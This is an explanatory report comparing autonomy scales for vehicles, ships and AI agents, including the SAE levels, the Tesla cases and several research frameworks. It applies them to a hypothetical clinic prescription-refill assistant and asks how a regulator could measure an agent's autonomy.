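China has written the levels into a binding rule. *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes GB 44721-2026 as the country's first national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, in force from July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard is mandatory. Declaring a level will not be enough to comply, because manufacturers will have to run simulations, closed-track tests and road tests, and manage safety throughout a vehicle's life. The standard also sets requirements for activating the system, displaying its status and monitoring whether the driver takes over, which matter most at level 3.

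US regulators have proposed a much simpler criterion for deciding which vehicles need a brake pedal. Federal brake rules require one, which makes little sense in a car with no driver. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the proposal would apply the requirement only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. An inspector can check for those by looking inside the car. Similarly, it is easier to establish whether the refill assistant has a password to the ordering system than to establish its level of autonomy.

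### Tesla and the boundary between levels 2 and 3

Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a Russian newspaper guide to the levels, lists Tesla, BMW and Ford among the makers of level 2 systems. Honda became the first manufacturer to sell a level 3 car in 2021. Tesla's features are the best-known test of the boundary between levels 2 and 3 because their names, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, suggest a level well above 2.

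California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles covered only levels 3 to 5. In correspondence with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2020 and 2021, Tesla classed the city-street version of Full Self-Driving as level 2. Its customers could therefore use the feature on public roads without the permits and reports that the state required from companies testing automated cars. Under J3016, having a supervising driver was not enough to make the feature level 2, because a level 4 design remains level 4 while a person supervises it during testing. The feature's level depended on what Tesla intended it to be, and Tesla had most of the evidence about that.

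The DMV had more success challenging Tesla's product names. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and that the agency would not suspend the licences. Tesla, which had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving, sued to overturn the finding.

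The department could accept Tesla's own classification and show that the advertising contradicted it, without proving that the cars had crossed into level 3. The UK Act goes further and makes it a criminal offence for a business to market a vehicle to end users as self-driving without authorisation. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explain that drivers who believe an assistance feature can drive the car may stop paying attention. Under a similar rule for medical software, a vendor that registered its product as a drafting tool could not advertise it as an autonomous prescriber.

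The Benavides case concerned a driver who did stop paying attention. In 2019 he was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned him 67 per cent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

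The case looks simple under J3016's definitions, because a level 2 driver has to watch the road and keeps that role even while neglecting it. But the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads for which it was not designed and had done too little to check that drivers were paying attention. J3016 does not help a manufacturer answer those arguments. It describes level 3 and 4 features as designed to enforce the limits of their operational design domain, but does not describe level 1 and 2 features that way.

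One jury's verdict sets no precedent, and an appeal court may decide differently. But the verdict suggests that a manufacturer cannot rely on a system's automation level to shift all responsibility to the user. If the refill assistant's vendor knew that clinicians approved orders without reading them, a court might hold that requiring a clinician's approval did not fully protect the vendor from liability.

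### From degrees to modes of operation at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with a scale of its own. Between 2018 and 2021 it reviewed its treaties to see how they would apply to autonomous ships, and it used four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board to take control
- Degree two: remote control, with seafarers on board
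- Degree three: remote control, with nobody on board
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship

The scale mixes who makes decisions with whether anyone is on board, so a ship that navigates itself while a crew looks after the engines does not fit neatly into any degree. The IMO also recognised that one ship could operate at several degrees during a single voyage.

The drafts of the IMO's code for autonomous ships refer to "modes of operation" instead of using the four degrees as regulatory classes, and they address which of a ship's functions run autonomously or by remote control. The drafting groups agreed that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode, but need not be on board. The IMO planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The degrees were useful for surveying existing law, which needed only a rough sorting, but a binding code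 has to specify what each function must do and who is responsible for it.

### How far the driving analogy holds for software agents

SAE International could divide driving into parts because driving is a single task. Every driver steers, watches and responds, so a level can assign each of those parts to a person or a machine. A general software agent might book a flight and then rewrite a company's accounts, and no single list of parts would cover both tasks. Interface concedes that vehicles have a narrower scope than AI agents.

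AI agents have no single task comparable to driving, but regulators can define one within a narrow sector. Renewing a prescription, for example, involves reading the patient's record, checking for drug interactions, choosing a dose and sending the order. A medical regulator could list these steps and specify which of them a clinician must perform. A trading regulator could do the same for placing an order on an exchange.

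Roads are unpredictable, but a manufacturer can restrict a feature to certain roads, speeds and weather. An agent with a web browser can reach almost any online service, and its environment changes whenever someone gives it another tool. A sector can still limit where such an agent operates. For example, the clinic could restrict the refill assistant to twenty low-risk drugs, adult patients and one record system, and the ordering software could reject any request outside those limits. The software would have to enforce the restriction, as J3016 expects at levels 3 and 4, because the Tesla case shows that a limit stated only in a manual may achieve little.

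A car at level 2 or 3 normally has one obvious person to hold responsible, the licensed driver. With a general agent, one person may write the request, another choose the permission mode and a third receive the alerts, or the request may come from another agent. Medical and financial law can partly fill this gap because they already identify the prescriber or the authorised firm. But no clinician is present when configuration E starts work at night. For that case, legislators could borrow the UK's approach of naming an organisation that is responsible for the system whenever no individual is in charge.

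The fallback is harder to transfer to AI agents. A car in difficulty can usually stop, and J3016 treats a stable stop as the way to reduce risk. An agent can also stop, but stopping does not recall an order that a pharmacy has already filled, and a refill held for a week may leave a patient without medicine. Each sector would have to define its own fallback, such as holding the order and alerting a named clinician within an hour.

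No SAE level depends on prior approval, because nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel in advance. A software agent's prescription, however, can be held until a clinician has read it, and configurations B and C both rely on this. The SAE levels also leave out the choice of when and where to travel. E adds a similar choice to D, since it decides when to start and which patients to handle. A medical regulator that copied the six SAE levels unchanged would therefore have no level for C and could not distinguish D from E.

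## What autonomy levels have been proposed for AI agents?

Researchers have proposed several autonomy scales specifically for AI agents. Most have five or six levels and run from a system that helps a person to one that works alone. The scales grade different properties, such as the user's role, the model's control over the software around it, or the authority that an organisation gives the agent. The same agent can therefore rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

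### Early scales and Google DeepMind's levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces graded automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model with separate levels for different types of automation, so a machine could rank high for gathering information and low for acting on it.

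In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AI in general. It was part of a framework for describing progress towards artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Lassiter and Bent reproduce its five levels of autonomy, which describe the part that the AI plays:

- Level 1, tool: a person fully controls the task and uses AI for the mundane parts
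- Level 2, consultant: AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it
- Level 3, collaborator: a person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals
- Level 4, expert: AI leads the work, while a person gives guidance or does some sub-tasks
- Level 5, agent: AI is fully autonomous

The framework also ranks ability, from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as ability improves. They give examples of the risks at each autonomy level. For instance, people who use AI as a writing tool may lose their writing skills, and AI at the expert level could displace many workers.

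The link to ability makes sense in a forecast, because few organisations would hand a whole job to a system that cannot do it. The link is less useful to a regulator, because all five configurations of the refill assistant run on the same model. Several later authors dropped it or graded ability separately. They also stopped reserving the word "agent" for the highest level because, as Lassiter and Bent point out, most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

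### Grading the user's role

Feng and colleagues named their five levels after the user's role instead of the AI's, which makes some labels easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's scale uses "consultant" for an AI system that a person calls on for help, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user, whom the agent calls on for help.

To show that an agent's level can change while its ability stays constant, Feng and colleagues imagine a single agent with one model and one set of tools. A user asks it to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent could handle the request at any of the five levels:

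| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Controls that the design must include | Example (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | The user and the agent edit a plan together and divide the tasks | Either can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | OpenAI's Operator |
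| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback, but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | The agent requests approval, and the user can set the conditions for this | Devin |
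| 5, observer | The agent produces the whole report alone; the user can read a log | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

Configurations A and B are level 1 because the agent acts only when the clinician requests or approves the action. C is level 4. D matches level 5 almost exactly, because the clinician has only a log and a way to stop the agent. If the clinic added a button for rejecting individual orders, D would no longer fit level 5, even if nobody used the button.

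The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is harder to apply. In the example, a level 3 agent asks the user what the report should contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both agents stop and wait for an answer, so a regulator would have to judge how open-ended each question was.

Feng and colleagues also caution against treating the levels as a measure of danger. They conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval. They leave open how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without thinking. If C's approvers did this, C would remain at level 4 even though their approval was only nominal.

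The scale is a poor fit for configuration E because it allows the user to be another AI agent. A second agent that has to ask E before it reserves pharmacy stock is at level 4, although no person is involved. It is also unclear who E's own user is, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and E starts work each night without a request.

### Grading the model's control over the program

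Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade how far the model determines what the surrounding program does:

- Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on the program's course. The program might simply display it.
- Router: the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and the values to give it.
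- Multi-step agent: the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and the program runs it.

The multi-step level is the first to include an execution loop. Critics who deny that autonomy has degrees consider that loop the only boundary that matters. In the clinic, A is a simple processor and B is a tool call. C, D and E are all multi-step agents, because the definitions do not depend on human approval.

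The highest level may also rank an agent that needs approval above one that acts without it. A programming agent that asks a person before running each command still writes and runs new code, so it seems to qualify as fully autonomous. D sends drugs to patients without approval, but it is one level lower because it calls only ready-made functions. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". That would probably exclude the supervised programming agent, but a regulator would then have to decide what counts as a constraint.

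Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as a system gains autonomy, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level. They collected statements about agents from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped the claimed benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. They then judged how autonomy affects each value. For example, an inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool at the tool-call level and set off a chain of errors at the multi-step level. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on published claims and reasoning, not on a count of accidents at each level. It also does not show that danger follows the order of the levels in every sector. Configuration B, for instance, would still be only a tool call without the clinician's signature.

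### Grading agents to allocate liability

In April 2025, Interface published a brief with the Ada Lovelace Institute to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The brief builds on *Levels of Autonomy*, an earlier workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, which described its taxonomy as preliminary. Interface's five-level scale combines three properties. Generality is whether the agent does a few narrow tasks or pursues open-ended goals. Control is whether the user or the system decides when the agent acts and how it completes a task. Access is how far the agent can reach outside tools and environments, from a closed system to the whole web.

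At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user keeps most of the liability. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and the developer bears more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift towards developers. Its summary puts this at level 3 but its main text puts it at level 4, so a clinic using a level 3 agent could not tell from the brief who would be liable.

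Interface expects the scale to influence design. If the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard, developers might prefer to build level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before a payment. Interface also warns that users who carry less liability at higher levels might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so it wants users to remain responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent.

The larger difficulty is that one number summarises three properties that do not always rise together. D has a narrow task and access to only a few systems, which suggests level 1 or 2, but it acts without approval, which suggests level 4 or 5. This matters for strict liability, which applies even to someone who took reasonable care. Interface's brief considers strict liability unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3 because those agents' actions are limited in range and scope, but the refill assistant could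 kill a patient while doing only one narrow task.

### Several dimensions instead of one scale

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and combine the grades into an "agentic profile". They profiled the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car.

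Their autonomy dimension adapts the SAE driving levels. It refers to a "principal", usually the person or people who direct the agent:

- Level 0: the system depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates
- Level 1: it can do a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight
- Level 2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time
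- Level 3: it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions
- Level 4: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them
- Level 5: it does all tasks without oversight or control

The generality dimension has its own five levels, from mastery of a single task to the full range of human intellectual work. Lassiter and Bent explain that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduced these levels because Morris and colleagues had treated generality as either narrow or general.

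A profile describes the refill assistant better than a single number does. Its generality stays low in every configuration, while its autonomy rises from about level 0 in A to level 3 in C and level 4 in D. A regulator could see from the profile that D is both specialised and independent. But a legislator who wanted a threshold would have to set one on each dimension or decide which combinations to restrict, and a firm could dispute any of the grades.

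The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the autonomy levels grade a system's ability or how it has been set up. Most of them describe what a system "can" do, and Lassiter and Bent cite this scale as one that relies on tests of capability. If "can" refers to ability, C could rank as high as D, since it could send the order if the clinic removed the approval step. C belongs at level 3 only if the level describes how the clinic has set up the system.

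### Grading what an organisation allows

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, address this ambiguity with two scales. The authors work for the oil company ExxonMobil and compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task by themselves and still need approval for it. One scale grades an agent's technical capability, from recognising patterns at level 1 to running a whole operation at level 5. The other grades the autonomy that the organisation allows:

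- Level 1, "hands on": a person does the work and calls on the agent for single, limited tasks
- Level 2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and a person carries out every action
- Level 3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, must be reversible or must come with a way of limiting harm
- Level 4, "mind on": people set goals and limits but do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible
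- Level 5, "mind off": people set policies in advance, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them

Reviewers start with capability, which sets the highest level the organisation may allow. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at level 1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it.

Two ExxonMobil systems show how this works. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its agents has capability level 3, but together they can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", so the company rates the whole system at level 4. The company lets it operate only at level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at level 2, because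 mistakes with physical equipment are often irreversible and could endanger people.

These cases show that a company can apply the scales, but Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the restrictions prevented any harm. They also leave it to future work to study how much reviewers' judgements vary. This is a significant gap because they hold that a rigorous scale must lead different reviewers to consistent conclusions.

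Level 3 creates a problem for a rule about approval, because an agent can qualify without needing approval if its actions are reversible. If the clinic held D's orders for an hour before sending them to the pharmacy, and a clinician who was watching could cancel any of them, D could join C at level 3. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels for regulated fields, avoids this by treating reversibility as part of agency, which it grades on a separate five-level scale. It argues that reversibility depends on the action and the tool, while the need for approval depends on how the organisation designs oversight. On that view, the hour's delay makes D's mistakes easier to correct but doesn't change its autonomy.

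*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a simpler scale of independence. At level 0 a system only observes, and at level 1 it analyses and proposes actions. At level 2 it may take a consequential action only after human approval or "equivalent external confirmation". At level 3 it acts independently within set limits, and at level 4 it may also delegate to others. The paper does not claim that these levels suit every purpose, but they clearly separate C, D and E. A legislator who borrowed them would need to remove "equivalent external confirmation" from level 2, because another AI model might supply it.

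Liu and colleagues instead combine autonomy with many other risks. Their framework assigns Feng and colleagues' levels 1 and 2 to a low tier, 3 and 4 to a medium tier, and 5 to a high tier. It also scores twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the scale of possible harm and the sensitivity of the data. A top score on any dimension places the system in the high tier, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious risk. Regulated data receive the top score, and a patient's medication list would normally count as regulated, so even configuration A would fall in the high tier with D and E. A company may find such caution useful in its own reviews, but the result would not help a medical regulator decide which configurations need a clinician's approval.

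### Scales that require competence

Some scales give an agent a higher level only if it does its work well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 that Mirsky proposed in 2025. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. A level 3 agent must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, so the paper places them at level 2.

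If the refill assistant in D were also bad at asking for help, it would stay at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, which gives higher levels to agents that know their limits. Feng and colleagues' scale would place it at level 5 because no person takes part in the work. A law that imposed stricter duties at higher levels of Mirsky's scale would therefore regulate D more lightly because of this weakness.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes a scale for medical agents that raises a similar question. At level 1, the agent answers queries or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. At level 2, it breaks down a task and uses specialised tools, and a clinician reviews the results before any clinical action. According to the paper, no current system fully reaches level 3, the highest level. Any clinic could already remove the clinician by deleting the approval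 step from C, so level 3 seems to require a standard of performance as well.

Other fields have their own scales. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a scale, modelled on the SAE levels, for systems that manage and analyse data. It grades how far work and responsibility pass from people to the agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades AI systems by the amount of human intervention in their research, from systems that perform calculations a person explicitly requests to systems that choose and pursue important problems without human involvement. It warns that its levels do not measure intelligence or scientific merit. Both scales run from level 0 to level 5, but a level 3 data agent and a level 3 AI scientist are not necessarily equally independent.

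### The refill assistant on the main scales

Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey shows how much definitions of an agent differ. One 2026 textbook includes "network optimization" among an agent's abilities, while an article from the same year describes agents as systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. Read strictly, the second description would exclude C and D, which work alone. The survey treats autonomy as one of five dimensions that make a system an agent, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

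The survey also reproduces a four-level OECD scale that grades only whether a person decides, approves, can intervene or has no involvement. The table below includes it with the scales above. Nobody has published where the invented refill assistant falls on any of these scales, so every entry is an interpretation. An asterisk marks an entry where the scale's wording would also support a different answer.

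| Scale and property graded | A: answers | B: drafts | C: asks before sending | D: sends, can be stopped | E: also starts and delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: the AI's role, linked to ability | 2, consultant* | 2, consultant* | 4, expert* | 5, agent* | 5, agent |
| Mitchell and colleagues: control over the program | Simple processor | Tool call | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
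| Interface: generality, control and access | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 by scope, 3–4 by control* | 1–2 by scope, 4–5 by control* | 1–2 by scope, 5 by control* |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy dimension only | 0* | 1* | 3 | 4* | 4 or 5* |
| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | 1, operator | 1, operator | 4, approver | 5, observer | 5, observer* |
| Zheng and colleagues: autonomy that the organisation allows | 1 or 2* | 2 | 3 | 4* | 4 or 5* |
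| OECD: the human's part in an action | None | Low* | Low | Medium | Medium* |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*: independence in acting and delegating | 1 | 1* | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the scales separate C from D because they give some weight to human approval. Mitchell and colleagues' scale does not separate them, because the approval step does not change the model's control over the program.

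B and C show the opposite pattern. The OECD scale puts them together because a clinician approves the order in both. Mitchell and colleagues separate them because the model in C also chooses the steps that lead to the order. Feng and colleagues also separate them, because the clinician directs the work in B but only approves its result in C. A regulator has a reason to separate B from C if it worries that clinicians will miss an error in the assistant's earlier choices, but not if it cares only about whether somebody authorised the prescription.

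D and E are the hardest pair to separate. The only scale that clearly separates them does so because E delegates work to other agents. If the clinic removed that power but still let E start work at night and choose patients, E would return to D's level. Interface does consider who decides when an agent acts, but its scale combines this with generality and access.

The numbers therefore mean little without the name of the scale. A contract that permitted "level 3 autonomy" would normally require the assistant to get approval before sending an irreversible order under Zheng and colleagues' scale, but would let it send the same order without approval under the last scale in the table. A statute that used a level number would have to set out its definition in full.

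The word "fully" is also ambiguous. Lassiter and Bent, citing earlier work, report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues had already listed two systems at level 5 in June 2025: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Both statements can be true, because a system can work without a user on one kind of task and still be unable to do every task without oversight.

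### Which of these properties can a regulator observe?

Human approval is among the easiest properties to observe. The clinic's ordering system can record each approval and whether the order could have gone out without it. This record would distinguish C from D, although the approval might still be a formality.

A regulator can also observe permissions, delegation and how a task begins. Logs can record whether a clinician or a timer started a task and whether the assistant passed part of it to another agent. These facts would distinguish E from D, though most published scales do not.

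An inspector can observe the model's control over the program if they can read the scaffold's code. A clinic may not have that code when it buys the assistant from a vendor, so the law would have to require the vendor to provide it. Judging reversibility requires knowledge of the sector as well as the software. Zheng and colleagues consider a change to stored program code reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. A prescription's reversibility depends on whether the pharmacy has dispensed the drug and the patient has taken it.

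It is much harder to observe whether a user is a collaborator or a consultant. The same screen may let a clinician edit the assistant's plan or comment on it, and two clinicians may use it differently. Capability, generality and an agent's awareness of its own limits are even harder to observe because they require tests, and a new model can change the results. Feng and colleagues propose having a user help the agent during such tests and recording how much help it needs.

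An organisation's written policy may not be enough to check the level of autonomy it allows. The organisation chooses that level itself, much as a carmaker assigns the SAE level of its own feature, and the software may let the agent do more than the policy allows.

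## Can an agent's autonomy level be measured?

A regulator who does not want to rely on a firm's description of its agent can test the agent, read its code or study records of its use. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same agent.

In the widest attempt to grade real products, Staufer and colleagues used public documents rather than experiments to place 30 agents on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5). Most of the products covered a range of levels, such as ChatGPT Agent, which ranged from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing them and at level 5 once they ran on automatic triggers. Such documents show which modes a vendor offers, but they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves in each one.

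### Assisted evaluation

Most tests of agents score how accurately they finish tasks alone. Feng and colleagues argue that such scores cannot reveal autonomy, which they treat as separate from capability. They sketch an alternative called an assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by to help the agent. The user can be a person or, in a simulation, another AI agent. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T, and proceeds in rounds:

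1. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it scores at least T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting its proposals, as an approver does at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also contributes expertise and preferences, as at level 3. The user's involvement keeps growing in later rounds until the agent passes.
4. The evaluator reads the log or diary of the user's involvement and assigns the matching level.

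Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

Suppose an evaluator sets T at 90% and gives the refill assistant a hundred invented requests. The assistant handles 72% correctly on its own. In the next round, a clinician rejects the bad orders, the assistant tries again, and the score rises to 93%, so the evaluator reports level 4. Months later the vendor installs a newer model, and the assistant scores 91% on its own. The evaluator now stops after one round and reports level 5, although the approval step, tools and permissions have not changed.

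This result is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision. The procedure finds the least involvement with which the agent can pass, which depends on how good the model is and on the pass mark, T, which they leave open. If T were 70%, the original assistant would have been at level 5 from the start.

Feng and colleagues also write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement the agent requests, and one reading of this avoids the problem. If the evaluator leaves configuration C's approval step switched on, the assistant cannot send any order alone, so it scores zero in the first round whichever model it uses and stays at level 4 after the update. Scores of 72% and 91% can arise only if the evaluator has disabled the approval step or if requests for approval depend on the model. In the second case, an update could change the agent's autonomy,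 because the new model might request approval less often. The published procedure does not specify what to do with built-in approval steps, and a legal version would have to.

Weak agents create the opposite problem, because a vendor could get a lower level by selling a worse product. Suppose configuration D, which sends orders without approval, scores only 60% alone. The procedure would then add an approver that D's design doesn't include, and might report level 4 for a system that sends every order by itself.

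Autonomy and capability are still distinct in these examples, but the test does not measure them separately. Zheng and colleagues criticise the five levels for including no explicit way to assess what an agent can do. An assisted evaluation with the approval step disabled is close to such an assessment. On Zheng and colleagues' two scales, the 91% score would be evidence about capability, and the approval step would be evidence about allowed autonomy.

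*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes the difference easier to see by measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task. At *k* = 0, this measures what the agent achieves alone. With no limit on *k*, it measures only whether the agent can solve the tasks. If one intervention per task was enough in the example, the original assistant would score 72% at *k* = 0 and 93% at *k* = 1. After the update, its score at *k* = 0 would be 91%, and a regulator could see that the model had improved without concluding that the clinic had loosened its controls.

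*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about agents for chemistry, proposes a ratio that ignores performance altogether. It divides the number of points at which a human must intervene by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

If configuration C makes five consequential decisions for each refill and stops for approval on one, its rate is 0.2. D's rate is zero. Switching to a new model changes neither rate. However, someone has to decide which decisions are consequential, and the ratio weights approval of the pharmacy and approval of the dose equally.

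### Why METR's time horizon does not measure autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic compared this with how long Claude Code worked without stopping, which was about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile.

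Anthropic points out that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs, and METR's tests involve no human interaction or real consequences. A clinic could use a model with a five-hour horizon in configuration A, where it only answers questions. A long horizon may be a reason to test a system more carefully, but it does not measure whether anyone approves the system's actions.

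Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean this kind of ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent's "performance frontier" across tasks of increasing complexity. The measure is meant to help people decide how to work with an agent on a given kind of task. If a statute referred to "measured autonomy" without defining it, the term could unintentionally be read this way, and the statute would then regulate the most capable models instead of the least supervised systems.

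### Code inspection

An inspector can avoid the influence of performance by not running the agent at all. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored agents from their source code. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Five were among the most popular projects that depend on it, and the researchers chose the other five for their significance. Three raters scored each application on five attributes:

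| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Isolated from the host computer | Access to the host computer and the internet | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No set end | 0.67 |
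| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa values, which equal 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The overall value was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial. Agreement was lowest on actions because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes the code harder to review. This is a problem for sectoral rules, which depend on knowing which actions a system can carry out.

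To assess human involvement, the raters looked mainly at the "human_input_mode" setting, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". They placed seven of the ten applications in the highest class. A medical regulator would want similar evidence about the refill assistant, and changing the model would not alter this setting.

Even so, the setting can mislead. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also written an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. In the clinic, an order could then go out because nobody had answered. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user and several others that do the work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, roughly this way. Their scoring rule puts mixed settings in the middle class, yet their final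 scores put Dream Team in the highest class and GraphRAG in the lowest.

They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. This cannot be settled from code, and the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Their scheme also leaves out how specific the agent's goals are, which would matter for configuration E because it chooses its own patients.

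Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. Code can show that C asks for approval, but not whether the clinician who receives the request has time to read it. An inspector who obtains a vendor's code also has to confirm that the clinic is running the same version with the same settings.

### Usage data

Records of use show what people and agents did. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models, but it could not link the calls into sessions. It also used data from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

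Anthropic found that Claude Code was working for longer without stopping, but only in the longest stretch of every thousand. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suggests that the new users, or a return from holiday projects to office work, may explain the decline. A regulator who measured autonomy by duration would have recorded a fall in autonomy despite no known change to the controls.

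New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Whichever explanation is right, a regulator using the same logs would rate experienced users' agents as more autonomous if it counted automatic approvals and less autonomous if it counted interruptions.

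The agent's own behaviour affects the figures too. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic does not know whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

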